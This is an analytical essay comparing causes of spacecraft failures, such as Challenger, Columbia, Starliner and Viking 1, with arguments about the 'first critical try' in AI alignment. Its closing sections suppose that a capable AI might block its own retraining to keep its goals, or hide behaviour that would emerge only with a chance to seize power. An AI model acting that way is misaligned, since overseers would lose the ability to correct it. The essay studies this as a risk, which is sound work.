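The review of the three Titan IV failures of 1998 and 1999 may be an example. According to Eleazer, a retired Air Force chief of staff on the review team blamed changes made to the management structure ten years earlier, and wanted to dismiss the people in charge and rehire those they had replaced. But most of the officers responsible had retired, and many of the experienced engineers had left the industry. The review instead recommended better teamwork, which was feasible but an odd remedy for the problem the general had described.

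It is less clear that a preference for fixable causes makes surprises look like mistakes, because engineers can usually fix the problem a new phenomenon causes once they understand it. After Orion's heat shield cracked unexpectedly on Artemis I, NASA changed the re-entry path of the next flight. An investigator looking for something to fix has no obvious reason to blame a technician's carelessness rather than a newly discovered leak. Investigators are most likely to leave out causes that would cost too much to change, such as a programme's budget or schedule.

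Investigators can also stop before they find a process error. Leveson found that several boards blamed software without examining its development in any depth. She had to look outside the official reports to learn how some of the errors arose and why nobody caught them.

### Successful missions have lapses too

Boards rarely investigate a mission that worked. If they did, they might find rushed reviews, missing paperwork and overworked staff there too.

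Suppose 80 percent of failed missions and 70 percent of successful ones had a lapse in their reviews. Learning that a mission had such a lapse would multiply the odds that it failed by only 0.80/0.70, or about 1.14. Someone who studied only the failures would see just the 80 percent figure, and could conclude that lapses were much more strongly linked to failure.

Now add an invented failure rate of 10 percent.

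| | Failed | Succeeded | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review lapse | 80 | 630 | 11.3% |
| No review lapse | 20 | 270 | 6.9% |
| All 1,000 missions | 100 | 900 | 10.0% |

The factor of 1.14 compares missions that had a review lapse with all missions. Their odds of failure are 1.71 times those of missions without a lapse, which isn't trivial. Even so, if the lapses caused that difference, eliminating all of them would prevent only about 31 percent of failures, although lapses occurred in 80 percent.

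None of the tallies of failures include a comparison with successful projects. Aloisio and Marais (2020), in *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations*, studied 30 accidents and 33 failed projects, including Challenger, Columbia, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the F-35 fighter and the Segway scooter. They identified 23 causes, most of which appeared in both groups, and concluded that accidents and project failures happen in similar ways. That may be right, but causes common enough to appear in both groups could well appear in successful projects too. Aloisio and Marais themselves note that people routinely break procedures because it saves time.

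The way Aloisio and Marais describe causes increases the risk that hindsight makes failures look more preventable than they were. On Deepwater Horizon, the crew could not bring the drill pipe pressure to zero during a safety test. They ran a second test on a different line and wrongly concluded that the well was sound. Aloisio and Marais removed these details and gave the general cause as somebody not properly addressing questionable test results. Most large projects probably have a case that fits that description.

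Kattakuri and Panchal studied ten failed launches and attributed some form of optimism bias to the people behind all ten. They blamed poor quality control and overconfidence for one of these failures, the launch of the Orbiting Carbon Observatory, even though the investigation board could not find a direct cause. In 2019, NASA traced the loss to faulty aluminium from a supplier that had falsified its test results, so the rocket's engineers may have been deceived rather than overconfident.

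The missing comparison with successful missions is a serious problem for claims about background conditions like complacency, haste and weak reviews, but much less so for a specific error that engineers can trace to the loss. Engineers can show that a wrong roll constant made the Centaur stage tumble without knowing how many successful rockets carried one. Investigators reproduced Ariane 501's failure by running its software along the flight's trajectory. For many losses, the proximate cause is therefore well established even when nobody can say how much the conditions behind it raised the risk.

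### Perrow, Leveson and Downer

Some theorists would reject the choice between a mistake and an unforeseen phenomenon. They describe accidents in which every part of the system was well understood, or in which people had good reasons for the mistaken belief that led to their deaths.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. Such a system is interactively complex, meaning its parts can affect one another in ways that neither designers nor operators expect. It is also tightly coupled, meaning one event follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Several small faults, none of them serious alone, can then combine into a disaster. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they come with the design, and he did not claim they would be frequent.

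In the kind of accident Perrow describes, several harmless faults combine. Engineers may have known about every fault while nobody had thought of the combination, so whether the cause was known depends on which of these is treated as the decisive fact. Few of the losses in this report fit Perrow's description well. Ariane 501 was tightly coupled, but a single overflow destroyed it. In most of these cases, one mistake got past a series of checks.

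Leveson accepts much of Perrow's account and applies it to software. She argues that engineers now build systems whose interactions nobody can fully anticipate. In most of the cases she studied, the components worked as specified but their combined behaviour was disastrous. Backup equipment can make matters worse by adding interactions. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she treats safety as a problem of control. Managers, engineers and regulators each set limits on what happens at the level below them, and accidents occur when a limit is missing or nobody enforces it.

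The near loss of the solar observatory SOHO in 1998 fits this description. SOHO had completed its two-year main mission when its operators revised their ground procedures, partly to cut costs. NASA had reduced its oversight of operations from a dedicated person to less than a tenth of one person's time. About three months before the accident, a fault in the ground software put the spacecraft into an emergency mode, and a shortcut during the recovery triggered the mode again. Someone recommended a full review of the software and procedures, but other work took priority. In June, errors in the revised software and in a routine manoeuvre cut off contact, which engineers took four months to restore.

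It would be hard to choose one of these decisions as the mistake that caused the accident. Under the knowledge test, though, SOHO still counts as a process error, spread over many people, because the operators had seen two emergencies and had a recommendation to find out why. Leveson's method is better at showing how the error built up, but applying it takes a great deal of work. Williams and colleagues point out that she needed 30 pages to apply it to the Milstar loss, even though she concentrated on the faulty software.

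John Downer, another sociologist, makes the most direct challenge in *"737-Cabriolet"* (2011), where he argues that engineers can't prove a complex machine is safe because every test and calculation rests on assumptions about how well it represents the real world. Some of those assumptions will be false despite good reasons to believe them, and he calls the resulting failures epistemic accidents. They are more likely in innovative designs, which fits the pattern of surprises in spaceflight.

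Downer's main example is a 1988 Aloha Airlines flight on which a large part of a Boeing 737's roof tore off and a flight attendant was swept out and killed. Boeing's engineers had expected reinforcing strips in the fuselage to stop a crack from spreading and let the air escape safely. Instead, small cracks around many rivets joined up. The official investigators blamed the airline's maintenance programme for missing the damage, while Downer emphasizes the engineers' false belief about how the fuselage would crack, and both explanations can be true.

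Downer's "epistemic accident" overlaps with the unforeseen phenomenon, but it depends on whether people had good reasons for a mistaken belief. Hindsight can distort that judgement too, because a belief looks foolish after it has led to the loss of an aircraft. On the other hand, an engineer defending a bad decision can always say that the belief seemed reasonable at the time. The leaking valve on the Atlas V in 2007 is a plausible epistemic accident if its engineers had good reason to trust their tests with nitrogen.

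### Challenger and Columbia

The two space shuttle disasters are hard to classify because NASA had seen both problems on earlier flights and misjudged how dangerous they were.

Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, and hot gas escaped through it. Engineers had already found damaged O-rings in boosters from earlier flights. The programme's rules required test firings at temperatures as low as 40 °F (4 °C), but according to Eleazer nobody had carried them out. On the eve of the unusually cold launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against going ahead. NASA officials challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the objection.

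That evidence lacked the same comparison. The engineers and officials concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, and damage had occurred in both cool and warm weather. In this case, leaving out the undamaged flights hid the danger. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster later added those flights and found that all four launches with joints at 63 °F or colder had shown heat damage, compared with only three of about twenty warmer ones.

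Eleazer says NASA "'managed' the problem out of existence" because the shuttle had to fly. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues instead, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), that managers and engineers gradually came to see a certain amount of O-ring damage as normal because each shuttle returned safely, and that they mostly followed the rules throughout. She calls this the normalization of deviance.

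Vaughan's account helps explain the accident, but it doesn't show that the accident was epistemic. The belief that the joint would hold in the cold was not well founded, because no one had run the tests that could have supported it. Perrow's theory also fits poorly, since one seal failed in roughly the way engineers had feared. The loss was partly an accepted hazard, because NASA had formally accepted some O-ring damage. The missing tests, and the failure to tell the most senior managers about the engineers' objection, were process errors.

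Columbia supports Downer's argument better. During its launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. Foam had come off on more than 80 percent of the missions for which NASA had suitable pictures. All those shuttles had returned, and managers had come to see foam mainly as a cause of repairs between flights. Many engineers doubted that something so light could break the hard edge of the wing. In July 2003, investigators fired a block of foam at a sample of the wing's edge and knocked a hole in it about 16 inches across.

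So a widely held belief turned out to be false, as Downer's theory requires. But nobody had tested the belief properly, although one experiment on the ground could have disproved it and the shuttle's original requirements did not allow debris to hit the vehicle at all. While Columbia was in orbit, some engineers asked for pictures of the wing, and managers did not obtain them. The case for a process error therefore seems stronger to me than the case for an epistemic accident, although the many successful flights made the error much easier to make.

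The shuttle also shows how poorly people judge risk in advance. Williams and colleagues reproduce failure probabilities that engineers estimated about twelve years after the first shuttle flight, when they already knew about Challenger. These estimates were many times lower than the figures analysts calculated after the shuttle retired. Hindsight can exaggerate how obvious a danger was, but the people involved may also have been far too confident.

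### One broken strut, two explanations

Two groups of investigators had nearly the same evidence about the loss of a Falcon 9 on 28 June 2015. A strut inside the second stage broke and released a high-pressure helium tank. SpaceX, which led its own investigation, said the strut had failed at about a fifth of its certified load, most probably because of defective material from a supplier.

NASA appointed its own reviewers and published a summary of their findings in 2018. The reviewers agreed that a defect was possible, but thought several other causes were just as credible, including damage during manufacture and incorrect installation. Their main finding was that SpaceX had made a design error by using an industrial-grade steel casting, rather than an aerospace-grade one, to carry a critical load at very low temperatures. SpaceX had not screened the parts adequately or followed the manufacturer's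 advice to use them at no more than a quarter of their rated strength.

SpaceX's account would class the loss as a component failure or a supplier's poor workmanship, while NASA's would class it as a design error. SpaceX stopped at the part it had bought, and the reviewers went on to ask why it had bought that part. The stop-rule could easily change a tally of kinds of mistake in this way, but it doesn't turn a mistake into an unforeseen phenomenon. On NASA's account, the decisive fact was available in the industry before the launch, because the manufacturer had already recommended a large safety margin. Even on SpaceX's account, engineers knew that a batch of castings can contain bad ones.

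### Causes that people had already recorded

Hindsight is much less of a problem when judging some failures, because the same thing had already happened to somebody else. In May 1991, Maxus 1, a European suborbital research rocket, took off from northern Sweden. It steered by swivelling its nozzle with hydraulic oil, and released the used oil overboard. The oil caught fire and burned the control cables, sending the rocket off course.

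Lockheed's first Athena rocket flew from California in August 1995. It also used hydraulic oil for steering and vented the oil near the nozzle. The oil caught fire and damaged a cable that the steering system needed. The rocket soon went out of control, and safety officers destroyed it. Both rockets used solid-fuel motors made by Thiokol, which makes it harder to argue that the earlier fire was too obscure for the Athena team to find.

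A rocket had failed in this way four years earlier, so here an investigator doesn't have to imagine how the danger looked beforehand or decide how much weight a vague memo deserved. Others in the industry knew the cause, which makes the second fire a process error by the knowledge test. How widely the findings about Maxus had circulated is a question about how engineers share information, and the answer doesn't make burning oil a new phenomenon.

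Other losses come close to this standard, such as the 1992 Atlas failure, which repeated one from 1991. When an Atlas engine lost its lubrication and shut down early in December 1980, investigators found several weak fittings in the lubrication system. According to Eleazer, people already knew about these weaknesses and could have fixed them cheaply, but the Air Force was about to phase out the rocket and had little interest. The Titan IV that broke up in August 1998 after a brief short circuit had a long history of wiring faults. That history is weaker evidence than an earlier crash, because many rockets with wiring faults reach orbit.

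Cheng and Smith counted earlier warnings in 11 of their 41 cases. That count doesn't depend on whether a danger looks obvious now, but people search the files harder after a loss, and some of the evidence they found was probably as ambiguous as the wiring faults. In the other 30 cases, the claim that engineers should have known depends more on judgement, so hindsight can distort it more easily.

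## How far has engineering discipline reduced losses?

Even if most space losses come from avoidable mistakes, engineers may not be able to avoid all of them. They have thousands of chances to make one on each project, and the people checking for mistakes make them too. Space engineers have been tightening and loosening their checks since the 1950s, so there is some evidence on how well the checks work.

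### From one failure in two to one in ten

Stephen Johnson, in *Success, Failure, and NASA Culture*, estimates that about half of robotic spacecraft once failed, and that new methods introduced in the 1950s and 1960s cut the failure rate to between 5 and 10 percent. Crewed flights failed even less often. He credits systems engineering, redundancy and environmental testing. Systems engineering uses formal requirements, reviews and cross-checks to make the parts of a project fit together. Redundancy means carrying a backup for something that might fail. In environmental testing, engineers expose hardware to the vibration, temperatures and vacuum it will meet in flight.

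Johnson gives no data for the estimate. The later figure looks about right, at least for launchers, since 5 percent of the American launches Schultz reviewed failed, as did 6.5 percent of the launches Go and colleagues counted. Neither set of launches goes back far enough to check the earlier figure.

Johnson also describes an exception, Wernher von Braun's team at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which built very reliable Saturn rockets without systems engineering. The team had stayed together for nearly four decades and had learned through some thirty years of tests and frequent failures, first in Germany and then in the United States. AI developers could not learn this way if a single failure were catastrophic.

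Two other changes in the same years could each have lowered the failure rate even if nobody had managed projects differently. Each failed flight exposed flaws that engineers could fix before the next one, and electronic parts became more dependable. Missions may also have become easier as agencies launched more satellites like those that had already worked. That probably explains less of NASA's improvement, because NASA was also attempting harder flights, to the Moon and other planets.

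Redundancy and environmental testing also protect against failures not caused by mistakes. A backup computer can save a spacecraft from a random fault, and testing in a vacuum chamber can reveal behaviour that nobody predicted. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from surviving worn-out parts and unforeseen behaviour rather than from preventing process errors.

To separate the effect of discipline from that of experience and better technology, one could relax discipline while experience and technology kept improving. NASA came close to doing this in the 1990s.

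### Faster, better, cheaper

By the 1980s, critics inside and outside NASA questioned whether the agency needed so much red tape. They mocked Cassini, a large and expensive Saturn probe, as "Battlestar Galactica". The loss of Mars Observer in 1993 showed that a traditionally managed project could fail too. Under its administrator Dan Goldin, NASA turned to smaller missions with lower budgets and lighter management, a policy called "faster, better, cheaper". Mars Pathfinder, which landed in 1997 and cost far less than the Viking missions of the 1970s, seemed to prove that the policy worked.

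Johnson writes that failures became more frequent but gives no rate. The political scientist Howard McCurdy, in his book *Faster, Better, Cheaper* (2001), counted 16 missions under the policy, of which ten succeeded and six failed, a failure rate of 37.5 percent. If the true rate had been 10 percent, the chance of six or more failures would have been about 1 in 300. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence against bad luck, because it treats the missions as independent, although Mars Polar Lander and the Deep Space 2 probes flew to Mars on the same spacecraft. The policy also attracted the most scrutiny after an unusually bad year, 1999, when WIRE, Mars Climate Orbiter, Polar Lander and Deep Space 2 all failed.

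Bad luck is therefore unlikely to explain all of the increase. But NASA cut budgets as well as checks, and tired or inexperienced people make more mistakes for the remaining checks to catch, so it might have lost some of these spacecraft even with its old reviews in place. Still, the increase suggests that experience and better technology had not made reliability automatic.

Johnson, drawing on the engineer Henry Petroski, describes a cycle in which success encourages engineers and managers to trim margins and checks until something fails, and the failure brings the checks back. After 1999, NASA gave its Mars programme more money and returned to traditional management. It landed both Mars Exploration Rovers in 2004, although their engineers still made mistakes. According to *Learning From NASA Mishaps*, an airbag and a parachute failed months before launch. Days before launch, engineers worried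 that a cable cutter might short-circuit, and the day before arrival at Mars they were concerned about the software that fired the explosive devices.

Cheaper missions can be better value even if they fail more often. Suppose, using an invented cost ratio, that NASA can buy three cheap missions for the price of one traditional mission. If the traditional mission has a 95 percent chance of success and the cheap ones succeed at McCurdy's rate of 62.5 percent, the cheap missions would produce 1.9 successes on average, about twice as many as the traditional one. An agency might reasonably prefer them if it can tolerate losing any single mission.

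### Small satellites

Many builders of small satellites also work with fewer checks. *Why Small Satellites Fail More Often Than Expected* (Oxford, 2025) cites a NASA figure of nearly 40 percent for small satellite failures over two decades, and gives a rate below 10 percent for companies that build large spacecraft. Oxford blames a habit of testing components separately without testing how the whole satellite behaves. The article also promotes a software maker's simulation tool for such testing, so his explanation warrants some caution.

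The 40 percent figure, which includes partial failures and launch failures, probably comes from a 2019 NASA study by Stephen Jacklin. He found that 24.2 percent of small satellites launched from 2000 to 2016 failed completely, 11 percent failed partially, and 6.1 percent were on rockets that failed. The rate of complete satellite failure was therefore about one in four, still far higher than Johnson's 5 to 10 percent.

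The builders of small and large satellites differ in too many ways for this gap to measure the effect of testing. Many small satellites are a university's first attempt, and have cheap parts and no backups because a replacement costs little. Their builders often knowingly accept a greater risk of failure, which accounts for some of the losses.

A recent NASA loss shows how accepting more risk can let through an elementary mistake. Lunar Trailblazer, a $72 million probe built by Lockheed Martin to map water on the Moon, stopped communicating a day after its launch in February 2025. A NASA review panel found that software meant to turn the solar panels towards the Sun had pointed them 180 degrees away from it. NPR's *NASA lost a lunar spacecraft one day after launch* (2026), based on the panel's report, says Lockheed Martin had not tested this software properly before launch. Controllers might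 have corrected the pointing, but errors in the fault-handling software made that difficult and then impossible.

NASA had placed Lunar Trailblazer in class D, its category for low-cost missions that are allowed more risk. Scott Hubbard, a former director of NASA's Ames Research Center, told NPR that class D was supposed to mean accepting a risk of less precise science, not of losing the whole mission. "Cheap failure is no good for anybody," he said. By the knowledge test, the loss of Lunar Trailblazer was a process error. NASA had accepted a less thorough development process, but nobody had identified this particular fault and chosen to accept it.

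### Why some mistakes still get through

Johnson guesses, from his own experience and conversations with other engineers, that 80 to 95 percent of failures ultimately come from human error or miscommunication. Most of the errors are mundane, which he thinks makes them hard to catch. People on a project carry out thousands of small tasks and exchanges every day, and any of them could ruin the mission.

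A simple model with invented numbers shows why good checking can leave a high failure rate. Suppose a mission starts with 100 mistakes, any one of which would destroy it, and the project's checks have a 99 percent chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance that they catch all 100, and the mission survives, is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. If the checks catch each mistake with a probability of 99.9 percent, the chance of survival rises to about 90 percent.

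| Chance of catching each mistake | 50 fatal mistakes | 100 fatal mistakes | 200 fatal mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% survive | 37% survive | 13% survive |
| 99.9% | 95% survive | 90% survive | 82% survive |
| 99.99% | 99.5% survive | 99% survive | 98% survive |

A project that catches 99 percent of its fatal mistakes may still lose most of its missions, and a more complicated spacecraft needs better checks to be as safe as a simpler one. If Johnson's failure rates came entirely from undetected fatal mistakes, the average number of these per mission would have fallen from about 0.7 to between 0.05 and 0.1. Discipline would have made checking roughly 7 to 14 times as effective, but a few missions would still fail because of simple mistakes.

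The model assumes every project is equally careful. If half of all projects caught every mistake and the other half caught 98 percent, the average would still be 99 percent, but about 57 percent of missions would survive instead of 37 percent. Almost all the losses would then come from the less careful projects, and an agency could gain more by finding those than by adding a review to every project.

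### When every check misses the same thing

The easiest way to catch 99.9 percent of mistakes is to combine several weaker checks. If each of three checks independently misses one mistake in ten, only one in a thousand gets past all three. But if one mistake in a hundred is of a kind that none of the three can detect, perhaps because all the reviewers rely on the same incomplete specification, the share of missions that survive falls from 90 percent to 33 percent. Adding more checks of the same kind could never raise that share above 37 percent. Adding one check of a different kind that caught half of all mistakes, including half of the hidden ones, would raise it to about 58 percent.

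People can also miss errors by trusting one another's signatures. In 2003, the NOAA N-Prime weather satellite fell over at a Lockheed Martin factory because 24 bolts were missing from the fixture that held it. Another team had removed them without telling anyone. *Learning From NASA Mishaps* reports that the procedure included several checks, but none of the people responsible looked at the bolts. An engineer did not follow the steps for reinstalling them, and the lead technician and quality assurance both stamped the paperwork without looking. Supervisors routinely allowed such sign-offs. The damage cost $223 million.

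In *Some not-so-intuitive lessons from key on-orbit failures and anomalies since 2005*, the chief safety and mission assurance engineer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, Jesse Leitner, traces failures or serious faults on six spacecraft to one manufacturing flaw in ceramic capacitors. The capacitors met the military's strictest standard, but its tests could not detect the flaw.

Landsat 8, an Earth-observation satellite, carried an instrument with two sets of electronics. About ten months after launch, one set began to leak current. Operators switched to the other, which also began to leak about five months after normal work resumed. The backup gave little protection because it contained the same sort of capacitor. Engineers powered up spare circuit boards and found two hot capacitors with a thermal camera. After X-rays showed nothing, they examined the capacitors with sound waves. About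 half of the parts from that batch had internal layers that were separating.

Engineers had seen the same flaw in 2007 while testing a solar observatory. They cut open a leaky capacitor, found separated layers, replaced it and left the rest of the batch in place. When a capacitor failed in orbit in 2014, the project called it a random failure. People on at least one classified mission had also found the flaw years before, but the warning did not reach NASA. Others in the industry therefore already knew about the flaw that mattered for Landsat 8, though secrecy partly hid it.

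Extra checks can do damage. For the satellite SAC-D, engineers screened power converters to NASA's highest standard, subjecting them to 3,000 times the force of gravity, although the manufacturer's limit was 500. The converters passed but later failed one after another in orbit. Backups kept the satellite working for its planned three years, and it failed after four. Leitner says there is no sign that any level of part screening affects a mission's reliability or lifetime. He presents no controlled comparison, and his slides concern individual parts, so they don't undermine the case for testing complete systems.

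### Do the lessons last?

If engineers learn from failures, later programmes should repeat fewer of the old mistakes. In *Recurring Causes of Human Spaceflight Mishaps during Flight Tests and Early Operations*, Barth, Lilley and colleagues (2020) looked for repeated causes in eight mishaps that happened early in a programme, from the Apollo 1 fire in 1967 to the 2014 crash of SpaceShipTwo, a tourist spaceplane. They listed the causes of each mishap, mostly from the official investigation reports, and sorted all 180 into categories.

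Inadequate technical controls or risk management contributed to all eight mishaps, incomplete procedures to seven, and failure to learn from earlier incidents to six. In those six, the relevant lesson already existed within human spaceflight or a related industry, but people had not shared, found or acted on it.

Apollo 1 caught fire on the ground in a cabin filled with pure oxygen, killing three astronauts. A piece of Apollo test equipment had burned in pure oxygen the year before, but the report on that fire was classified. After Apollo 1, congressional hearings found that Kennedy Space Center's safety staff were not getting test procedures in time to review them. This was still happening in 1981, when technicians entered a compartment of the first space shuttle that was still full of nitrogen, and three of them died.

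The shuttle's first launch a month later was almost a disaster too. Engineers expected a pressure wave when the boosters ignited, but they had estimated its strength using a much less powerful missile motor. The real wave buckled a strut supporting an oxidizer tank. If the tank had ruptured, the shuttle and its two astronauts would have been lost.

These examples show that particular lessons were lost, but the categories are too broad to show that discipline has not improved. "Inadequate technical controls" covers both a poor safety analysis and a weak readiness review, and an investigation of a fatal accident would probably find at least one of these. Like the tallies of failures, the study includes no successful missions for comparison. The shuttle flew 135 missions and lost two, so its organizations could have had all nine of the most common types of cause and still flown most missions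 safely.

Barth and colleagues checked their results in two other ways. A researcher outside the team applied the same categories to 513 recommendations made by NASA's safety advisory panel over four decades, and five of the most common types matched. The team also compared the eight mishaps with investigations from the shuttle's last years, and six of the nine most common types appeared in both. The checks make it less likely that the choice of these eight mishaps produced the pattern.

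Gaps in organizations' records are more direct evidence of forgetting. Barth and colleagues list 20 serious problems from earlier missions, including an accidental abort on Apollo 10, and could find no proper investigation report for most of them. *Learning From Software Failures* (Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with ten software engineers at a national space research centre, whose department supports about 15 missions. The engineers mostly learned from failures informally, and some failures recurred because people were short of time, colleagues had left or nobody enforced the process. The sample is small, and two of the ten engineers co-wrote the study.

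### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule took off with its first crew on 5 June 2024. On the approach to the International Space Station, five thrusters failed and the capsule could no longer move forward. The crew recovered four and docked. NASA then decided to bring Starliner home empty, so the astronauts spent 286 days in orbit instead of the expected eight to ten. A different thruster failed during the return. If the one remaining backup had also failed, any crew aboard would have died, according to the investigators' report quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them*.

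Boeing and NASA had plenty of warning about Starliner's thrusters. Some had failed on both earlier uncrewed flights, in 2019 and 2022, and tests before the first flight had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than the limits for which Boeing had qualified them. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without solving the heating problem, and investigators concluded that in doing so it had mischaracterized how serious the problem was. According to Universe Today's *Report Blames NASA and Boeing for Botched Starliner Flight Test*, they also found that engineers had relied too much on designs approved for other uses. The engineers of Genesis and Ariane 501 had relied on heritage designs in much the same way.

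Starliner was therefore partly an accepted hazard and partly a process error, because people knew about the overheating and misjudged it. NASA said in February 2026 that engineers were still looking for the technical root cause. Until they find it, nobody can rule out that an unforeseen phenomenon in the thrusters also contributed.

The investigators named three root causes, all organizational: NASA's distant management, poor systems engineering at Boeing, and NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts, which led it to accept more risk. For 41 months of the five years before the flight, the programme was within six months of a planned launch date. Some staff felt they had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. One told the investigators, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed" (Spaceflight Now, *Independent report sharply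 criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight*, 2026).

The same NASA programme oversaw SpaceX, whose capsule had by then completed or begun 13 crewed flights for NASA and seven private ones. So NASA's light oversight of its contractors and its desire to have two of them can't be the whole explanation. The cause that applied only to Boeing was its systems engineering. But a comparison of two companies is weak evidence, and SpaceX's success shows only that light oversight doesn't always lead to failure, not that it was safe.

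NASA was also slow to learn from the flight. At first it let the programme that managed Starliner investigate itself, a decision that Isaacman called "inconsistent with NASA safety culture" (Wattles, 2026, *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’*). It chartered an independent team in February 2025, eight months after the launch, and a year later declared the flight a Type A mishap, its most serious class. The investigators recommended this classification partly so that the flight would be entered in NASA's mishap database, where later engineers could find it.

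### Other mishaps reported in 2026

In June 2026, NASA published its report on damage to a 70-metre antenna in California that communicates with distant spacecraft. *Human Error Caused a $4.1 Million Mishap at NASA's Deep Space Network* (Rabie, 2026) reports that the investigators blamed weak software, human error and an undocumented failure, and found that operators had been working beyond their usual roles to keep the site running. No mission was lost, but the antenna was still out of service when NASA's report appeared.

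A Vulcan Centaur rocket failed on 15 November 2026. Its maker, United Launch Alliance, soon found that the first-stage engines had not received enough fuel (Wall, 2026, *ULA traces Vulcan Centaur rocket failure to 'inadequate fuel supply'*). The fuel shortage is at most a proximate cause, and we can't tell from it alone whether somebody made a mistake. Investigators were still looking for the root cause three days after the launch.

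## Which kind of failure do the arguments about AI alignment predict?

The record of lost spacecraft can support opposite conclusions about AI alignment. Most losses came from mistakes, so careful developers might avoid most failures. But NASA and its contractors were careful by most standards and still lost spacecraft. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every kind of thinking, to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like today's methods. He thinks AI developers are in a much worse position than NASA was, because they don't understand what they are building.

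### What makes a try critical?

Much of the dispute is about the first critical try, which is the first time an AI system could cause irreversible catastrophe if its alignment has failed. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the research institute MIRI, made this idea central to a list of dangers he published in 2022. He writes that people could work out how to align a superintelligence if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone.

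The phrase "critical try" describes how bad a failure would be, not how likely it is. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that taking a sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since the water might contain a deadly poison, but nobody worries because it almost certainly doesn't. He adds that people sometimes get difficult things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising under similar conditions with less at stake. Two months before Apollo 11, Apollo 10 flew nearly the whole mission without landing. In Carlsmith's view, the real worry about AI is that developers may not be able to practise like this.

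After SpaceX's first Starship blew up in April 2023, Yudkowsky used the launch to illustrate his argument. He meant that SpaceX would have failed if it had needed a safe landing on the first attempt, but many readers thought he was blaming the company for a cheap and sensible test. One critic objected that he was confusing having no chance to experiment beforehand with having no chance to retry afterwards.

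*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) distinguishes between retrying parts of an effort and retrying the whole effort. France fought many battles against Germany in 1940 and could survive losing some of them. But once German troops had come through the Ardennes forest, France couldn't go back to 1929 and build its border fortifications differently, so it had only one attempt at the war as a whole. Yudkowsky accepts that researchers learn something from experiments on weaker AI systems, but he doubts they learn enough.

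Yudkowsky and many other researchers disagree about how much preparation is enough. In a comment under the essay, the AI safety researcher Sam Marks agrees that critical tries will come. He thinks the chance of disaster at each one depends heavily on how much work researchers have done with weaker systems, how much time they had for it, and how similar those systems were to the dangerous one. Marks says the essay didn't change his mind because the disagreement is about quantities, and Yudkowsky doesn't estimate how much the earlier work would help.

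### If most failures are mistakes, care should prevent most of them

The hopeful argument needs four premises:

1. Most space losses came from process errors.
2. Most alignment failures would come from process errors too.
3. Careful work prevents most process errors.
4. AI developers will work that carefully before their systems can do irreversible harm.

The tallies support the claim about space losses, although unforeseen phenomena may have contributed to between a tenth and a third of them. Careful work also seems to prevent most mistakes, if Johnson is right about how much NASA's methods reduced failures.

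The argument is much weaker where it moves from rockets to AI, because the share of failures that come from surprises depends on how much people already know. A tally of failures from the early 1940s, when Caltech engineers were still learning why their rocket motors exploded, might have looked quite different from one for 1990 to 2006. AI developers may be closer to the Caltech engineers than to the builders of a modern Atlas rocket.

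It is also doubtful that developers will be careful enough. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now* describes a "Wild West feeling" among the teams that train and evaluate models at AI companies, and says people there have worked sixty-hour weeks since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Much of Lockheed Martin's staff on the two Mars spacecraft that failed in 1999 worked similar hours. The speaker's account is one person's impression, but AI companies have an obvious reason to hurry, since each fears that a rival will get ahead.

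The best reply is that competition also rewards companies for understanding their models. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* makes this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The argument is that customers want a system they can control, so a company that learns how its models work will beat one that only makes them bigger. That seems right for faults that customers notice, such as misunderstood instructions. But a model that would misbehave only if it had a chance to seize power could sell well until then, so the market would do little to correct the fault.

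AI developers also have advantages that spacecraft engineers lack. They can run a model thousands of times, stop it, examine its internal calculations and retrain it. If the Titan programme could have flown the Milstar mission repeatedly before the real launch, somebody would have noticed that the rocket tumbled every time.

### Viking 1 and the broken repair link

Yudkowsky answers the point about retraining with an example from Mars. On 11 November 1982, controllers sent new software to Viking 1, a lander that had worked on the surface for six years. Its battery was wearing out, and the update was meant to make it stop discharging at a minimum voltage instead of after a fixed time. The update also overwrote the software that pointed the lander's antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. Engineers tried to work out where the antenna was pointing, but never regained contact.

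This was almost certainly a process error by the knowledge test. The lander's programmers had decided where to store the antenna software, so nobody needed a new discovery to avoid overwriting it.

Yudkowsky argues that software updates made Viking 1 easier to repair but no less remote. He compares them to an aeroplane's wings, which hold up its weight but don't remove it. When a mistake damaged the repair mechanism, the engineers were no better off than if they had never had one.

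Retraining an AI depends on a similar link. Developers have to notice the flaw, they have to be in control of the system, and the training has to change what they think it changes. A mistake could prevent any of these. A capable AI could also prevent them deliberately to keep its current goals, whereas Viking 1 lost its link by accident.

The example somewhat understates the value of software updates, though. Without them, the lander would have had no remedy for any software fault in six years. The loss shows that a repair link can fail, but retraining may still usually work when developers need it.

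### Ordinary mistakes may be enough

The loss of Viking 1 suggests how AI alignment could fail without any new phenomenon. Careful organizations still make mistakes that get past their checks, as expected in a project with thousands of chances for error. Some of these mistakes would be catastrophic in an AI able to do irreversible harm, and nobody would be left to investigate and build a better one. So developers who matched NASA's standards and encountered no new phenomena would still be taking a serious risk.

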